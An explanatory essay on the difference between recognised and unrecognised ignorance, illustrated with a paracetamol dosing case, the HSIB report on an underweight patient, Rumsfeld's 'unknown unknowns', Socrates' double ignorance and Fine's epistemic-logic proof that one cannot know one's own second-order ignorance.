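# Knowing what one does not know: ignorance, ignorance of one's ignorance, and when to defer to others

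## What is the difference between ignorance and ignorance of one's ignorance?

Ignorance means not knowing something. Philosophers, logicians, economists and psychologists distinguish ignorance that a person recognizes from ignorance that a person doesn't notice. The difference affects what the person does next. Someone who knows they lack an answer can look it up, ask, wait, or leave the matter to someone else, but someone who doesn't notice has no reason to do any of these and goes ahead. Socrates makes a version of this point in Plato's *First Alcibiades*, and it has since appeared in formal logic, economics, hospital safety and, recently, research on AI systems that answer questions they should decline.

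### Four doctors and one dose

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a common painkiller that damages the liver in overdose. Adults usually take up to one gram at a time, up to four times a day, but very light adults need less. HSE's *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg*, guidance from Ireland's health service, sets a limit of 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per dose, so a woman of 34 kilograms should get about 500 milligrams, half the usual amount. British guidance has the same limit for paracetamol given through a drip, but British organisations have disagreed about tablets, according to HSIB's *Unintentional paracetamol overdose in adult inpatients with low bodyweight*, a report from the body that then investigated accidents in English hospitals. To avoid that disagreement, suppose this woman is given paracetamol through a drip, and four doctors each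 say how much she should get.

Ruth knows the rule and says 500 milligrams. Tom remembers that something changes for very light patients, but not what, so he says that he does not know. Helen has also considered weight, but she is certain that the lower limit applies only under 30 kilograms, so she says one gram. Paul also says one gram, because he has always given adults that dose and has never considered that an adult's weight could matter.

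A person is ignorant of whether a claim is true if he knows neither that it is true nor that it is false. By this definition, Tom, Helen and Paul are all ignorant of whether this woman needs less than the usual dose. Helen counts as ignorant even though we would ordinarily say she is wrong instead. She doesn't know that the woman needs less, and she can't know that the woman doesn't, because that is false.

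Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, distinguishes this "logical view" of ignorance from two others. On the "standard view", being ignorant of a claim is simply not knowing it, and on the "new view", it is lacking a true belief in it. The choice matters for lucky guesses. If Tom tossed a coin and came to believe, correctly, that the half dose was right, he would have a true belief without knowledge, and on the new view he would no longer be ignorant. That result doesn't help us decide whether Tom should act on his own judgement, because he would still have no reliable way to choose the next patient's dose.

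Tom's ignorance is *recognised* because he knows that he has it, while Helen's and Paul's is *unrecognised*. Helen and Paul would write identical prescriptions, but Helen has considered whether p and settled on a false answer, whereas the question has never occurred to Paul. His condition is *unawareness*, which Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), being aware of a claim means being able to entertain it, so Helen is aware of p even though she rejects it.

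Ignorance and ignorance of one's ignorance are easy to confuse. A prominent tradition in economics defines an agent as unaware of something if he does not know it and does not know that he does not know it. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects that this definition wrongly counts some people as unaware of things they are thinking about. In his example, an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is unprofitable and is committing fraud to hide it. The investor does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know, because he thinks he does. The definition therefore implies that he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it.

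Holliday adds that the two conditions can be connected. The investor may be so sure of himself because a certain sophisticated type of fraud has never occurred to him. If he were told about it, he might realise that none of his checks ruled it out. Paul is in the same position. He has no view on whether weight matters, and because the question never came up, he firmly and falsely believes that one gram is right. So asking which kind of unrecognised ignorance a person has makes little sense unless we specify what the ignorance is about.

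### Evidence for Helen, a question for Paul

Helen needs evidence against what she believes. If she sees the right page of the prescribing guide, she will change her answer, or at least she ought to. But she won't look for the page, so it has to reach her through a colleague or a routine check. Paul could have the patient's weight in front of him and still write one gram, because he would not realize that the dose depends on weight. He needs somebody, or something, to prompt him to consider whether it does.

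HSIB investigated a case that comes close to this. In January 2020 an English hospital admitted an 83-year-old woman, whom the investigators call Dora, and a doctor prescribed one gram of paracetamol four times a day. Nobody weighed her for twelve days, and she turned out to weigh 40.5 kilograms. Staff entered a later reading on her medication chart on 28 January, but nobody questioned the paracetamol for another nine days. The hospital had a guideline that suggested a lower dose for patients under 50 kilograms. To use it, as HSIB observed, staff would have had to know that they needed help with prescribing paracetamol, and the drug was so familiar that they rarely thought so. "You don't think 'What's the patient's bodyweight?'", one of them told the investigators. Another, a junior doctor, always asked about weight, the liver and overdose, but could not recall how the habit had formed.

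It is less clear whether the dose killed Dora. She died on 8 February, and the coroner concluded that the prescribed dose was too high and had contributed to her death. An independent adviser to HSIB thought that sepsis, rather than her low weight, had made the drug toxic to her. The case is good evidence that people can have both the fact and the rule available and still not ask the question, but weaker evidence of how much harm this did.

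Ireland's health service, the HSE, counted 248 reported incidents involving paracetamol and patients under 50 kilograms between 2021 and 2025. Nearly all were harmless, and the two patients who needed treatment recovered. Recurring themes included wrong weights in the records and prescriptions written with no weight recorded. A missing weight suggests that nobody asked for it, while a wrong weight can mislead a prescriber who did ask.

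Staff at Dora's hospital hoped for an electronic prescribing system that would require the patient's weight and flag the risk. This would help Paul, because he would see the question even if he hadn't thought of it. But someone has to think of the question before it can be built into the system. Dora's family doctor already used an electronic system, and it showed no alert when the doctor simulated the same prescription for a 35-kilogram patient. HSIB also warned of alert fatigue, the tendency to stop heeding alerts that come too often.

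The hospital pharmacist's case is harder to classify. On 31 January the pharmacist noticed Dora's low weight and asked for a smaller dose of heparin, which prevents blood clots, but left the paracetamol alone, and could not explain afterwards why the paracetamol had not come to mind too. This looks more like a lapse of attention than like Paul's blank. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, illustrate the difference with a Sherlock Holmes scene in which Inspector Gregory overlooks the fact that a dog did nothing in the night. Gregory had every concept he needed to think about the dog, so Holmes only had to mention it. Someone who lacked the concept would have to learn it before a reminder could work.

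The philosopher Rik Peels, whose 2023 book is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance*, draws finer distinctions. Someone's ignorance is "unconsidered" if they would assent at once if the matter came up. It is "deep" if they could consider the matter but would need more evidence to form a belief, and "complete" if they lack the concepts or abilities to consider it at all. Paul's ignorance is probably deep, because he can understand the rule but would have to look it up.

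### Rumsfeld's unknowns

Most people know this subject through Donald Rumsfeld. On 12 February 2002, when he was US Secretary of Defense, a reporter asked him whether there was evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, since some reports had found no direct link. He answered that there are "known knowns", "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", "the ones we don't know we don't know" (CNN transcript, *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002). In his terms, Ruth's dose is a known known and Tom's is a known unknown.

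Helen and Paul both fit the words "don't know we don't know", but Rumsfeld seems to have had only cases like Paul's in mind. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he explains unknown unknowns as gaps "that we don't know exist" and gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. None of his three categories is specifically for things that people are sure of but wrong about, and the people who believe those things take them for known knowns.

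A few minutes earlier in the same briefing, Rumsfeld had said of chemical, biological and radiation capabilities that "we know that Iraq has those". After the invasion of 2003, searchers found no stockpiles of such weapons. If he meant what he said, he made the same mistake as Helen. A reporter also asked him whether the link with terrorists was an unknown unknown, and he declined to say. It could not have been an unknown unknown in the sense of unawareness for anybody in the room, because the reporters had just raised it.

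Rumsfeld had picked up a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on ballistic missiles. Members worried that some intelligence briefers who had no information about a possible activity concluded that it had not happened. A briefer who reasons this way moves from Tom's condition to Helen's without learning anything.

An older scheme does have room for Helen. The philosopher Ann Kerwin and the surgeon Marlys Witte drew up a "map of ignorance" which appears in *Taxonomies of the unknown* (2019). It has a separate entry for errors, "all the things you think you know but don't", as well as entries for taboos and for things too painful to know. The better-known summary of Kerwin's ideas, which Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, traces to a paper of 1993, is a table with "known" and "unknown" along both sides.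 Such a table has four cells and none of them is for errors, which may be why errors so easily drop out of the discussion. The vocabularies match roughly like this:

| Condition | Example | Rumsfeld | Kerwin and Witte | Peels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised ignorance | Tom | known unknown | known unknown | suspending or undecided |
| Unrecognised: thinks he or she knows | Helen | no separate term | error | disbelieving |
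| Unrecognised: unawareness | Paul | unknown unknown | unknown unknown | unconsidered, deep or complete |

### Confidence and metacognition

The four doctors are simplified cases. A real Tom might lean towards the half dose, and a real Helen might be 90% sure of her cut-off rather than certain. *Confidence* is the probability that someone gives to his or her own answer being right, whether in words, in numbers or in behaviour. Psychologists also speak of a "sense of knowing" that comes with a decision. The leading theory equates the confidence people report with the probability that they are right, though *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* disputes this. *The samplr package* reviews earlier experiments in which people were, on average, more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. It is therefore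 useful to ask people how confident they are, although some, like Helen, may be confident and wrong.

Unawareness differs from low confidence. Helen gives p a low probability and would bet against it, while Paul, who is unaware of p, would not bet either way. In Schipper's behavioural test, if a person is unaware of an event, neither the event nor its opposite affects that person's choices. If asked how confident he is in one gram, Paul will give a high number, which won't show where the problem is.

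*Metacognition* covers the judgements people make about their own knowledge and performance. Psychologists divide the field into monitoring, which is noticing how well one knows something, and control, which is what one does about it. *A Special Issue Introduction* gives looking things up and asking questions as examples of control. Control depends on monitoring, and *Negative emotion can be “more negative” for those with high metacognitive abilities* points out that people who do not know that they do not know have little chance of seeking what they lack. *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task* also distinguishes local self-assessments, such as "I don't know this dose", from global ones, such as "I am weak on doses". A doctor who is modest about pharmacology in general can still be sure of a wrong dose for a particular patient.

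### What Tom can do

Of the three who are ignorant, only Tom has a reason to do something about it, and he has four courses open to him.

- He can **abstain** and write no prescription, which leaves him as ignorant as before and the patient in pain.
- He can **inquire**, by weighing her and looking up the rule. This takes time, but he keeps the decision and learns the answer.
- He can **ask for advice** from the pharmacist and then decide for himself.
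- He can **hand the decision over**, so that the pharmacist or a senior doctor sets the dose. Tom may then never find out what the rule was.

*Deference* means letting someone else's judgement replace or outweigh one's own, in belief or in decision. Handing a decision to someone else is deference in decision. Advice is less clear. Tom defers in belief if he drops his own leaning because the pharmacist disagrees, but not if he treats the pharmacist's answer as one more piece of evidence and keeps his own view.

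All four happened on Dora's ward within about a day. On 6 February a blood test showed a liver enzyme at twenty times its level two days earlier. A junior doctor took the result to a senior colleague, who named paracetamol as one possible cause and advised stopping the drug while they tested for it. The next day's test suggested an overdose. When the ward team could not get a line into Dora's vein for the antidote, they passed that task to specialists, though they lacked skill rather than knowledge. The antidote started almost ten hours after the team prescribed it, partly because of the wait for the line.

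Deference had also helped to hide the problem. A junior doctor told HSIB that once the pharmacist's signature is on the chart, "you know it's ok". Other staff felt reassured because Dora's family doctor had prescribed the same dose at home, but the family doctor had not adjusted it for her weight either.

How could Helen or Paul find out, when they feel just as Ruth does? How sure must Tom be before he acts alone, and how can he tell whose judgement to trust over his own? The same questions arise when a machine gives the answers or the advice.

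## Why did Socrates say that only those who think they know make mistakes?

In the *First Alcibiades*, Socrates talks with Alcibiades, a young Athenian who is about to enter politics. Alcibiades is the ward of Pericles, the city's leading statesman, and has no doubt that he can advise the Athenians about what is just. Socrates argues that he can't. He also claims, more generally, that only people who wrongly think they know something make mistakes about it. People who do know it don't make mistakes, and neither do people who know that they don't know it. If Socrates is right, Tom, the doctor who admits that he doesn't know the dose, is harmless, and all the danger comes from Helen and Paul.

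Ancient readers took the dialogue to be by Plato, but modern scholars disagree about whether he wrote it. Clark, in *The Greater Alcibiades*, reports that most of the major Platonists had dismissed it as spurious, but she found many of their reasons very weak because they would count equally against dialogues that Plato undoubtedly wrote. Who wrote the dialogue doesn't affect how good its argument is.

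### How Alcibiades finds out

In Plato's *Alcibiades 1* (in W.R.M. Lamb's translation of 1927), Socrates asks whether just things are expedient, meaning to one's advantage. Alcibiades answers that some are and some aren't. He also thinks that everything just is noble, but that some noble things are bad, since a man who goes to rescue a friend in battle may die while those who stayed behind get home safely. Socrates then asks how much he values courage. Alcibiades would rather die than be a coward, so he has to count courage among the best things, and he comes to agree that whatever is noble is, to that extent, good, and that good things are expedient. Since he also holds that just things are noble, it follows that all just things are expedient, which he denied at the start.

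Alcibiades says that he no longer knows what he is saying, because his view keeps changing. Socrates asks whether he would also waver if someone asked him whether he had two eyes or three. Alcibiades thinks he would give the same answer every time, and agrees that this is because he knows. Socrates concludes that if a person gives contradictory answers about something against his will, he must be ignorant of it. The words "against his will" exclude people who are lying or joking.

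Not all ignorance makes people waver, however. Alcibiades doesn't know how to climb up to heaven, but he doesn't waver about it. He can't cook, so he leaves the food to a cook. On a ship he wouldn't agonise over which way to push the tiller, because he would leave it to the helmsman "and be quiet". He stays calm about these things because he knows that he doesn't know them. So if he wavers about justice, he must have thought he knew what it was, as well as being ignorant of it.

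### The argument

Socrates now generalises from the cook and the helmsman:

1. People set about doing something when they think they know what they are doing.
2. People who think they do not know hand the matter over to others.
3. So people who do not know something, and know that they do not, make no mistakes about it.
4. People who know make no mistakes either.
5. Everyone either knows, or does not know and is aware of it, or does not know and thinks that he does.
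6. So the only people who make mistakes are those who do not know but think that they do.

He adds that this ignorance does most harm when it concerns the most important matters, which are the just, the noble, the good and the expedient. Alcibiades has just wavered about all of these, so Socrates says he is "wedded to stupidity", like most of the men who run Athens.

Socrates claims only that whenever people make a mistake, they wrongly think they know. Someone who wrongly thinks they know may still get things right by luck. Paul fits the argument too. He is unaware of the question about weight, but he thinks he knows the dose and acts on that belief.

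Later Platonists called Alcibiades' condition "double ignorance". *Involuntary evil and the socratic problem of double ignorance in Proclus* explains that Proclus, who taught in Athens in the fifth century AD, understood it as ignorance of one's ignorance combined with a conceit of knowledge. Proclus used it to explain how people who want what is good can still do wrong without meaning to. A century later Olympiodorus, in *On Plato First Alcibiades 10–28* (translated in 2016), told his students in Alexandria that people in simple ignorance know that they do not know, while people in double ignorance firmly suppose that they do. He also thought that double ignorance spreads, since people who have it try to teach others what they don't understand.

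Olympiodorus noticed a state that the argument leaves out. When Alcibiades says that he keeps changing his mind, he is in the "borderlands" between double and simple ignorance, because at one moment he thinks he knows and at the next he doesn't. Most people who are unsure of something are in these borderlands. A doctor who is 70% sure of a dose is between thinking he knows it and thinking he doesn't, and Socrates gives him no advice about whether to write the prescription.

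### Who passes the test of contradiction

Helen would pass this test. If we ask her ten times what the woman should get, she will say one gram every time, and her answers to related questions will be consistent too. The test detects conflicts between a person's beliefs, but a person can be wrong without any such conflict. Checking an AI system by asking it the same question many times has the same weakness.

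Socrates also applies the test to disagreements between people. In *Socrates 3.3*, an annotated text of the dialogue, he says that those who know a subject agree with each other, and that people who disagree about it do not know it. This works badly on the ward, where Helen and Paul agree and are both wrong. Ruth disagrees with them and is right, but by this test she would be ignorant because of their mistake.

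Olympiodorus saw that agreement isn't proof. Renaud, in *The Elenctic Strategies of Socrates*, quotes his example of the followers of Democritus, who all agreed that empty space exists. Olympiodorus thought they were all wrong. The Democriteans now look closer to the truth than he does, so he is probably the better example of someone consistently wrong.

People who do know can also fail the test. As Renaud says, if I contradict myself, I must be wrong somewhere, but the contradiction doesn't show where. Alcibiades may have been right that justice sometimes does more harm than good, and wrong to accept one of the steps Socrates offered him. Renaud thinks some of those steps are doubtful. At one point Socrates uses a Greek phrase that can mean either "to behave well" or "to be happy", and shifts from one meaning to the other.

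Socrates could reply that someone who understood justice would have noticed the slide in the argument, just as nobody could argue Alcibiades into believing he had a third eye. But this sets a very demanding standard for knowledge. Many people know things they couldn't defend against a clever questioner. It seems safer to treat a contradiction as proof that something is wrong and a good reason to look further, without concluding that the person knows nothing about the subject.

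### People who know and still slip

Ruth knows the rule, but she could still write 5,000 milligrams when she meant 500. Or her attention could lapse, as the pharmacist's did in Dora's case. So it seems that people who know can still make mistakes.

One reply is that when Ruth's pen slips, she thinks she is writing 500 but isn't. She knows the right dose but is mistaken about what she is doing, and Socrates did say that people act when they think they know *what they are doing*. This reply preserves his conclusion, but only by counting any unintended error as a case of thinking one knows. It also changes the practical lesson. More modesty about pharmacology wouldn't have helped Ruth, but a colleague reading the prescription might have.

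Another reply is that Plato means something stronger by knowledge than we usually do. Liu (2022), in *Ignorance in Plato's Protagoras*, discusses a passage where Socrates compares knowledge to the skill of measuring. Things look bigger when they are near, and so do pleasures, but someone who can measure isn't misled by how they look. On this account, a person who eats too many pastries and says he knew better didn't know in the full sense. People with this kind of knowledge would seldom go wrong, but Liu reads Plato as leaving open that they sometimes hold false beliefs in particular situations. This reply therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Socrates made.

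### When there is no helmsman

Alcibiades can sit quietly on the ship because there is a helmsman on board. If the helmsman falls overboard, somebody who knows that he can't steer will have to take the tiller. Similarly, if Tom is the only doctor on the ward at night and a patient is in pain, prescribing nothing could also be a mistake.

Olympiodorus partly allows for this. He says that errors come either from ignorance or from force, and that Socrates is discussing only errors of ignorance. In his own example, a traveller who knows the road doesn't get lost, and neither does one who knows that he doesn't know it, because he won't set out. But some people have to set out. Others choose to, knowing that they are guessing, because they would rather gamble than ask or are ashamed to admit that they don't know. People often act without thinking that they know, contrary to the argument's opening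 premise.

The best defence of Socrates is to distinguish a mistake from a bad result. If Tom has to act, and chooses as carefully as anyone could with what he knows, perhaps he has made no mistake even if the patient suffers. Knowing that he is guessing should also make him guess more cautiously. The senior doctor in Dora's case was cautious in this way, and advised stopping the paracetamol before the cause was certain. Recognising ignorance improved that decision without anyone handing it over to someone else. But it couldn't guarantee a good outcome, and it doesn't help people who know they are guessing and gamble anyway.

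### Choosing the helmsman

A passenger who knows he can't steer may hand the tiller to a man who can't steer either. Dora's doctors made this kind of mistake when the pharmacist's signature reassured them. Such cases seem to refute the claim that people who recognise their ignorance make no mistakes.

Socrates has a good answer. Handing over the tiller is itself an action, and by his own account people act when they think they know what they are doing. The passenger knows that he doesn't know how to steer, but he thinks he knows who does, and he is wrong about that. So his mistake does come from thinking he knows something that he doesn't. Socrates can keep his conclusion that only those who think they know make mistakes, but he has to give up the step before it, because knowing that you are ignorant of steering doesn't protect you from mistakes about who should steer.

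He also cannot avoid the problem by letting someone else choose the helmsman, since he would then have to choose that person. At some point he has to rely on his own judgement or on luck. Plato himself raises this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates doubts that a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

The *First Alcibiades* suggests one way to tell whether someone knows a subject. Socrates says that it is good evidence of knowledge if a person can point to somebody he has taught. The man who taught Alcibiades his letters passes this test, but Pericles doesn't. Alcibiades calls Pericles' two sons simpletons and his own brother Cleinias a madman, and he can't name anyone whom Pericles made wiser. Zeno, by contrast, made two Athenians wise. The test is useful for reading or playing the harp, where anyone can see that the pupil has learned. It is less useful for justice, because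 you would have to know something about justice to recognise a pupil who had learned it. In any subject, a person can also fail the test because he teaches badly, even if he knows the subject well.

I think most people would still accept a narrower version of the argument. If you know you are ignorant of something, are free to wait, and can identify someone who does know, you can avoid the mistakes your ignorance would otherwise cause.

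### What the craftsmen knew

The trial speech in Plato's *Apology* (in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914) makes choosing a helper even harder. The oracle at Delphi had said that nobody was wiser than Socrates. This puzzled him, because he didn't think he was wise at all, so he questioned people with a reputation for wisdom. The first was a politician who thought he knew important things but didn't. Socrates decided that he was slightly wiser than the politician, since he at least didn't think he knew them. He also questioned poets. Almost any bystander could explain their poems better than they could, yet they thought that being poets made them wise about everything else.

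The craftsmen were different because they did know things that Socrates didn't. But because each of them was good at his craft, he thought he was also very wise about "the other most important matters", and so didn't recognise his ignorance of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to defer, because it is sensible to ask someone with proven skill, but that skill may make the person too confident about matters just beyond it, as when a fine surgeon gives poor advice about drug doses.

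Socrates asked himself whether he would rather have both the craftsmen's knowledge and their folly, or neither, and he chose neither. That is reasonable as a choice about how to live, but a shipowner hiring a crew might prefer a helmsman who has both. The story is also weak evidence about how often skilled people think they know more than they do, because it is Plato's version of a defendant's account of his own interviews.

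### Asking someone and finding out

In the *First Alcibiades*, people who see their ignorance hand the matter over to others, but in Plato's *Meno*, a boy who sees his starts to work the answer out. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet. He asks the boy, one of Meno's household slaves, how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, because he assumes that doubling the area requires doubling the side. Socrates extends the drawing, and the boy counts sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, gets nine square feet, and says that he doesn't know.

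Socrates tells Meno that the boy is now better off. Earlier, the boy would have happily told any number of people that the side had to be double, and he would never have looked for an answer he thought he already had. Now he wants to find it. Socrates asks more questions and leads him to the diagonal of the original square, which is the right length.

The boy's first answer was confident, and if Socrates had only repeated the question, he might have kept saying "double". He changed his mind because he could work out what followed from his answer and count the squares. Checking an answer this way is a better test for someone like Helen than waiting for her to waver, but she needs something to check it against.

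The *First Alcibiades* also allows for inquiry. Early on, Alcibiades admits that he would never have been willing to investigate something he thought he knew, which the commentary in *Socrates 3.2* sums up as "Unrecognized ignorance blocks knowledge." Later, in *Alcibiades 1*, Socrates asks him when he thought he was ignorant of justice, and Alcibiades can't name a time. So he can't have discovered what justice is, because he never had a reason to start looking.

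### Why Socrates did not simply defer

Socrates says that he knows almost nothing of importance. By his own argument he ought to find someone who does and leave matters to them, and in a way he tried. In the *Apology* he describes asking Callias, a rich man with two sons, whom he would hire to make them good. Callias could hire a horse trainer if his sons were colts, Socrates says, but he asks who has the same skill with human beings. Callias recommends Evenus of Paros, who charges five minae. Socrates calls Evenus blessed, if he really has the skill, and says no more about hiring him. The fee was not much of a guide to Evenus's skill either, since Zeno had charged twenty times as much.

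There may have been no expert on goodness for Socrates to defer to, as passengers defer to a helmsman, and it is hard to see how he could have recognised one. Passengers who know nothing about steering can still judge a helmsman by whether the ship arrives. But to judge whether Evenus makes people good, Socrates would already need to know a fair amount about what a good person is, which is what he wanted Evenus to teach.

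*Socratic Ignorance, Intellectual Humility and Intellectual Autonomy* defends Socrates more generally. It argues that people should usually accept what a real expert tells them, as a patient should accept a doctor's warning about smoking, but that they need independent judgement to tell good sources from bad ones, and that Socrates' questioning was a way of telling them apart. It similarly holds that Socrates never doubted that the god was telling the truth through the oracle, and was trying to work out what the god meant. This reading fits his remark that the god cannot lie, but it fits less well with his statement that he went to the politician hoping to prove the oracle wrong.

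### Was Socrates ignorant?

By the definition used for the four doctors, Socrates is ignorant of what virtue is, and he recognises his ignorance, as Tom does. *Socratic Ignorance, Intellectual Humility and Intellectual Autonomy* describes him in much the same way. Liu disagrees, arguing that in Plato's Socratic dialogues ignorance includes being ruled by how things look, as well as lacking knowledge. An ignorant person has false beliefs about what is good or bad in particular situations and is lastingly deceived about himself, usually because he thinks he knows what he doesn't. On Liu's account, Socrates lacks knowledge but isn't deceived in this way, so he is somewhere between knowledge and ignorance.

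Part of Liu's case rests on Greek vocabulary. Socrates often says that he does not know, but according to Liu he never calls himself *amathēs*, the usual word for an ignorant person. Olympiodorus, however, applied the related noun *amathia* to both simple and double ignorance, and thought both were shameful, though simple ignorance less so.

Everyone agrees that Socrates lacked knowledge and knew that he did, so the choice of words matters mainly because Liu's account also implies something about how to help people. If Helen merely has one false belief about paracetamol, reading the right page of the prescribing guide will correct it. If she is ignorant in Liu's sense, the page will still correct that belief, but she will be just as sure of herself about the next drug.

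## Can one know that one is ignorant of one's own ignorance?

If Ruth tells Helen that her cut-off is wrong, Helen may come to accept that she never knew the right dose. But then she knows about her ignorance, so she is no longer ignorant of it. It seems that Helen can't find out that she is ignorant of her own ignorance without ceasing to be so. In *Ignorance of ignorance*, Fine (2017) proved a general version of this idea using epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge.

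### What a person knows about her own knowledge

Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p". In the standard models, which go back to Jaakko Hintikka (1962), an agent knows that p if p is true in every situation that she might be in, for all she knows. Williamson (2013) points out in *Very Improbable Knowing* that this would be circular as a definition of knowledge, but it is meant only to help us work out what follows from what. The agent in these models is also an ideal reasoner, who knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what she knows.

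Whatever a person knows has to be true, so Kp implies p. Two further principles concern what she knows about her own knowledge:

- Positive introspection: if she knows that p, she knows that she knows it (Kp → KKp).
- Negative introspection: if she does not know that p, she knows that she does not know it (¬Kp → K¬Kp).

Helen is a counterexample to negative introspection. She doesn't know that one gram is the right dose, because it isn't, but she has no idea that she doesn't know. Positive introspection seems more plausible, and Fine's proof depends on it.

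### A thermometer that may be stuck

Suppose a nurse reads 5 degrees on a medicine fridge's thermometer, and only two situations are possible. Either the thermometer works and the fridge is at 5 degrees, or the thermometer is stuck at 5 and the fridge has warmed to 12. If the thermometer works, the nurse knows the temperature and can rule out the second situation, but if it is stuck, she can't rule out either.

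Now suppose the thermometer is stuck and the fridge isn't at 5 degrees. The nurse doesn't know that the fridge is at 5 degrees, because it isn't. She doesn't know that it isn't, either, because for all she knows the thermometer works. So she is ignorant of whether the fridge is at 5 degrees. She can't know that she is ignorant, because she can't rule out that the thermometer works, in which case she would know the temperature. She also can't know that she *isn't* ignorant, because she is. She is therefore ignorant of whether she is ignorant, which is *second-order ignorance*.

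The model assumes that reading a working thermometer is enough to know the temperature, so she can rule out a stuck thermometer when hers works, even though the display looks the same either way. If she could never rule out a stuck thermometer, she would never know the temperature, and she could work that out for herself. She would then be in Tom's position in both situations. So she can be ignorant of her ignorance only because what she can rule out differs between the two situations.

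### Fine's proof

Fine calls a person *Rumsfeld ignorant* of whether p if she is ignorant of whether p and doesn't know that she is. This is the same as unrecognised ignorance. The proof has four steps.

1. Second-order ignorance implies ordinary, first-order ignorance. Suppose someone is not ignorant of whether p. Then she knows that p is true or knows that it is false. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows, so she knows that she isn't ignorant. She therefore isn't second-order ignorant.
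2. Second-order ignorance and Rumsfeld ignorance are equivalent. If she is second-order ignorant, she is ignorant (by step 1) and doesn't know it, so she is Rumsfeld ignorant. Conversely, if she is Rumsfeld ignorant, she doesn't know that she is ignorant, and she can't know that she isn't, because that is false. So she is second-order ignorant.
3. Nobody can know that she is Rumsfeld ignorant. She would have to know this: "I am ignorant of whether p, and I don't know that I am." Then she would know the first half, that she is ignorant. But the second half would have to be true as well, so she would not know it. That is a contradiction.
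4. So nobody can know that she is second-order ignorant. If she knew it, she could infer from step 2 that she was Rumsfeld ignorant, and step 3 rules that out.

Step 3 applies a result by the logician Frederic Fitch, who showed in 1963 that nobody can know a truth of the form "p, and I don't know that p".

Fine explains why the conclusion is surprising. In principle, a person could list everything she knows. If p isn't on the list, it seems she could see this and conclude that she doesn't know p. But she would also have to know that the list was complete. When the thermometer is stuck, the nurse can't know this, because for all she knows, "the fridge is at 5 degrees" belongs on her list too.

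Fine also describes second-order ignorance as a "black hole" from which there is no epistemic escape, which seems too strong. The theorem is about one person at one time. A colleague with a second thermometer can know that the nurse is ignorant of her ignorance, and tomorrow the nurse can know that she was ignorant of it today. The proof also allows for her fetching the second thermometer herself, but she would need a reason other than knowing that she is ignorant, such as a routine.

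### Three profiles

If the nurse is second-order ignorant, then by step 4 she doesn't know it, and she can't know that she isn't. So she is ignorant of whether she is second-order ignorant, which is third-order ignorance, and the same reasoning applies at every higher order. For any question, then, a person either isn't ignorant, is ignorant and knows it, or is ignorant at every order.

Socrates' three groups are similar to Fine's profiles, except that everyone in his last group wrongly thinks they know. Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, add belief to the logic and prove that someone who believes something false and believes that she knows it is second-order ignorant. Helen is an example. But someone can also be ignorant at every order without thinking that she knows. The people Olympiodorus placed in the borderlands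 suspect that they don't know but haven't settled the matter, so they fit Fine's last profile but not Socrates' last group.

Aldini and colleagues also describe a "Socratic" agent, who knows both that she believes something and that she doesn't know it. She can't be second-order ignorant of it, even if her belief is false. If Helen said "I think the cut-off is 30 kilograms, but I don't know that", she would still be wrong about the dose, but she would have a reason to look it up.

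The three profiles depend on the system of logic that Fine chose, which logicians call S4. He compares it with three others:

| System | What it assumes | Which kinds of ignorance are possible |
|---|---|---|
| T | Whatever one knows is true | Any pattern of orders |
| S4 | T plus positive introspection | Recognised ignorance, or ignorance at every order |
| S5 | S4 plus negative introspection | Recognised ignorance only |
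| S4M | S4 plus the principle that, for any question, one may know the answer for all one knows | Ignorance at every order only |

In T, someone could be ignorant at exactly the prime-numbered orders, and she could know about her ignorance at any order. Oddly, this means that a person who knows less about her own knowledge can know more about her ignorance. S5 and S4M are implausible descriptions of real people, because S5 rules out cases like Helen's and S4M rules out cases like Tom's.

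### Being wrong about something or other

Ruth might accept that she can't know of any particular dose that she is ignorant of her ignorance about it. Fine proves that in S4 she can't even know that there is *some* dose in the prescribing guide about which she is confidently wrong. The result holds for any subject that consists of a finite list of claims, whether the ignorance extends to all of them or to at least one.

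Suppose Ruth knows that she is second-order ignorant about drug A or drug B. Suppose also that it is in fact drug A. Then she can't rule out a situation in which she knows the answer about A. By positive introspection, she still knows in that situation that she is second-order ignorant about one of the two. She also knows there that it isn't A, so she knows that it is B. But by step 4, nobody can know that. With more drugs, the same argument eliminates them one at a time.

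This is hard to accept, because a doctor who has been corrected many times, and who remembers a thousand doses, seems to know that she has some of them wrong without realising it. One explanation is that she has very good reason to think so but does not know it. Another is that positive introspection is false.

### How tall is the tree?

Philosophers disagree about positive introspection partly because they disagree about what knowledge is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, those who think that we can always tell by reflection whether our beliefs are well founded tend to accept it, and those who think that knowledge depends on how reliably a belief was formed tend to reject it. Hintikka defended positive introspection only for a very strong kind of knowledge, where no further inquiry could give the person a reason to change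 her mind. The nurse knows the temperature because her thermometer works, but if she has never checked the thermometer, it is unclear how she could also know that she knows.

Dutant's *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* sets out a more general argument of Williamson's line by line. Mr Magoo looks at a tree that is 100 inches tall. He can judge its height by sight only to within an inch, so if the tree is 1 inch taller than some height, he doesn't know that it isn't that height. Suppose he knows about this margin for error. He also knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall.

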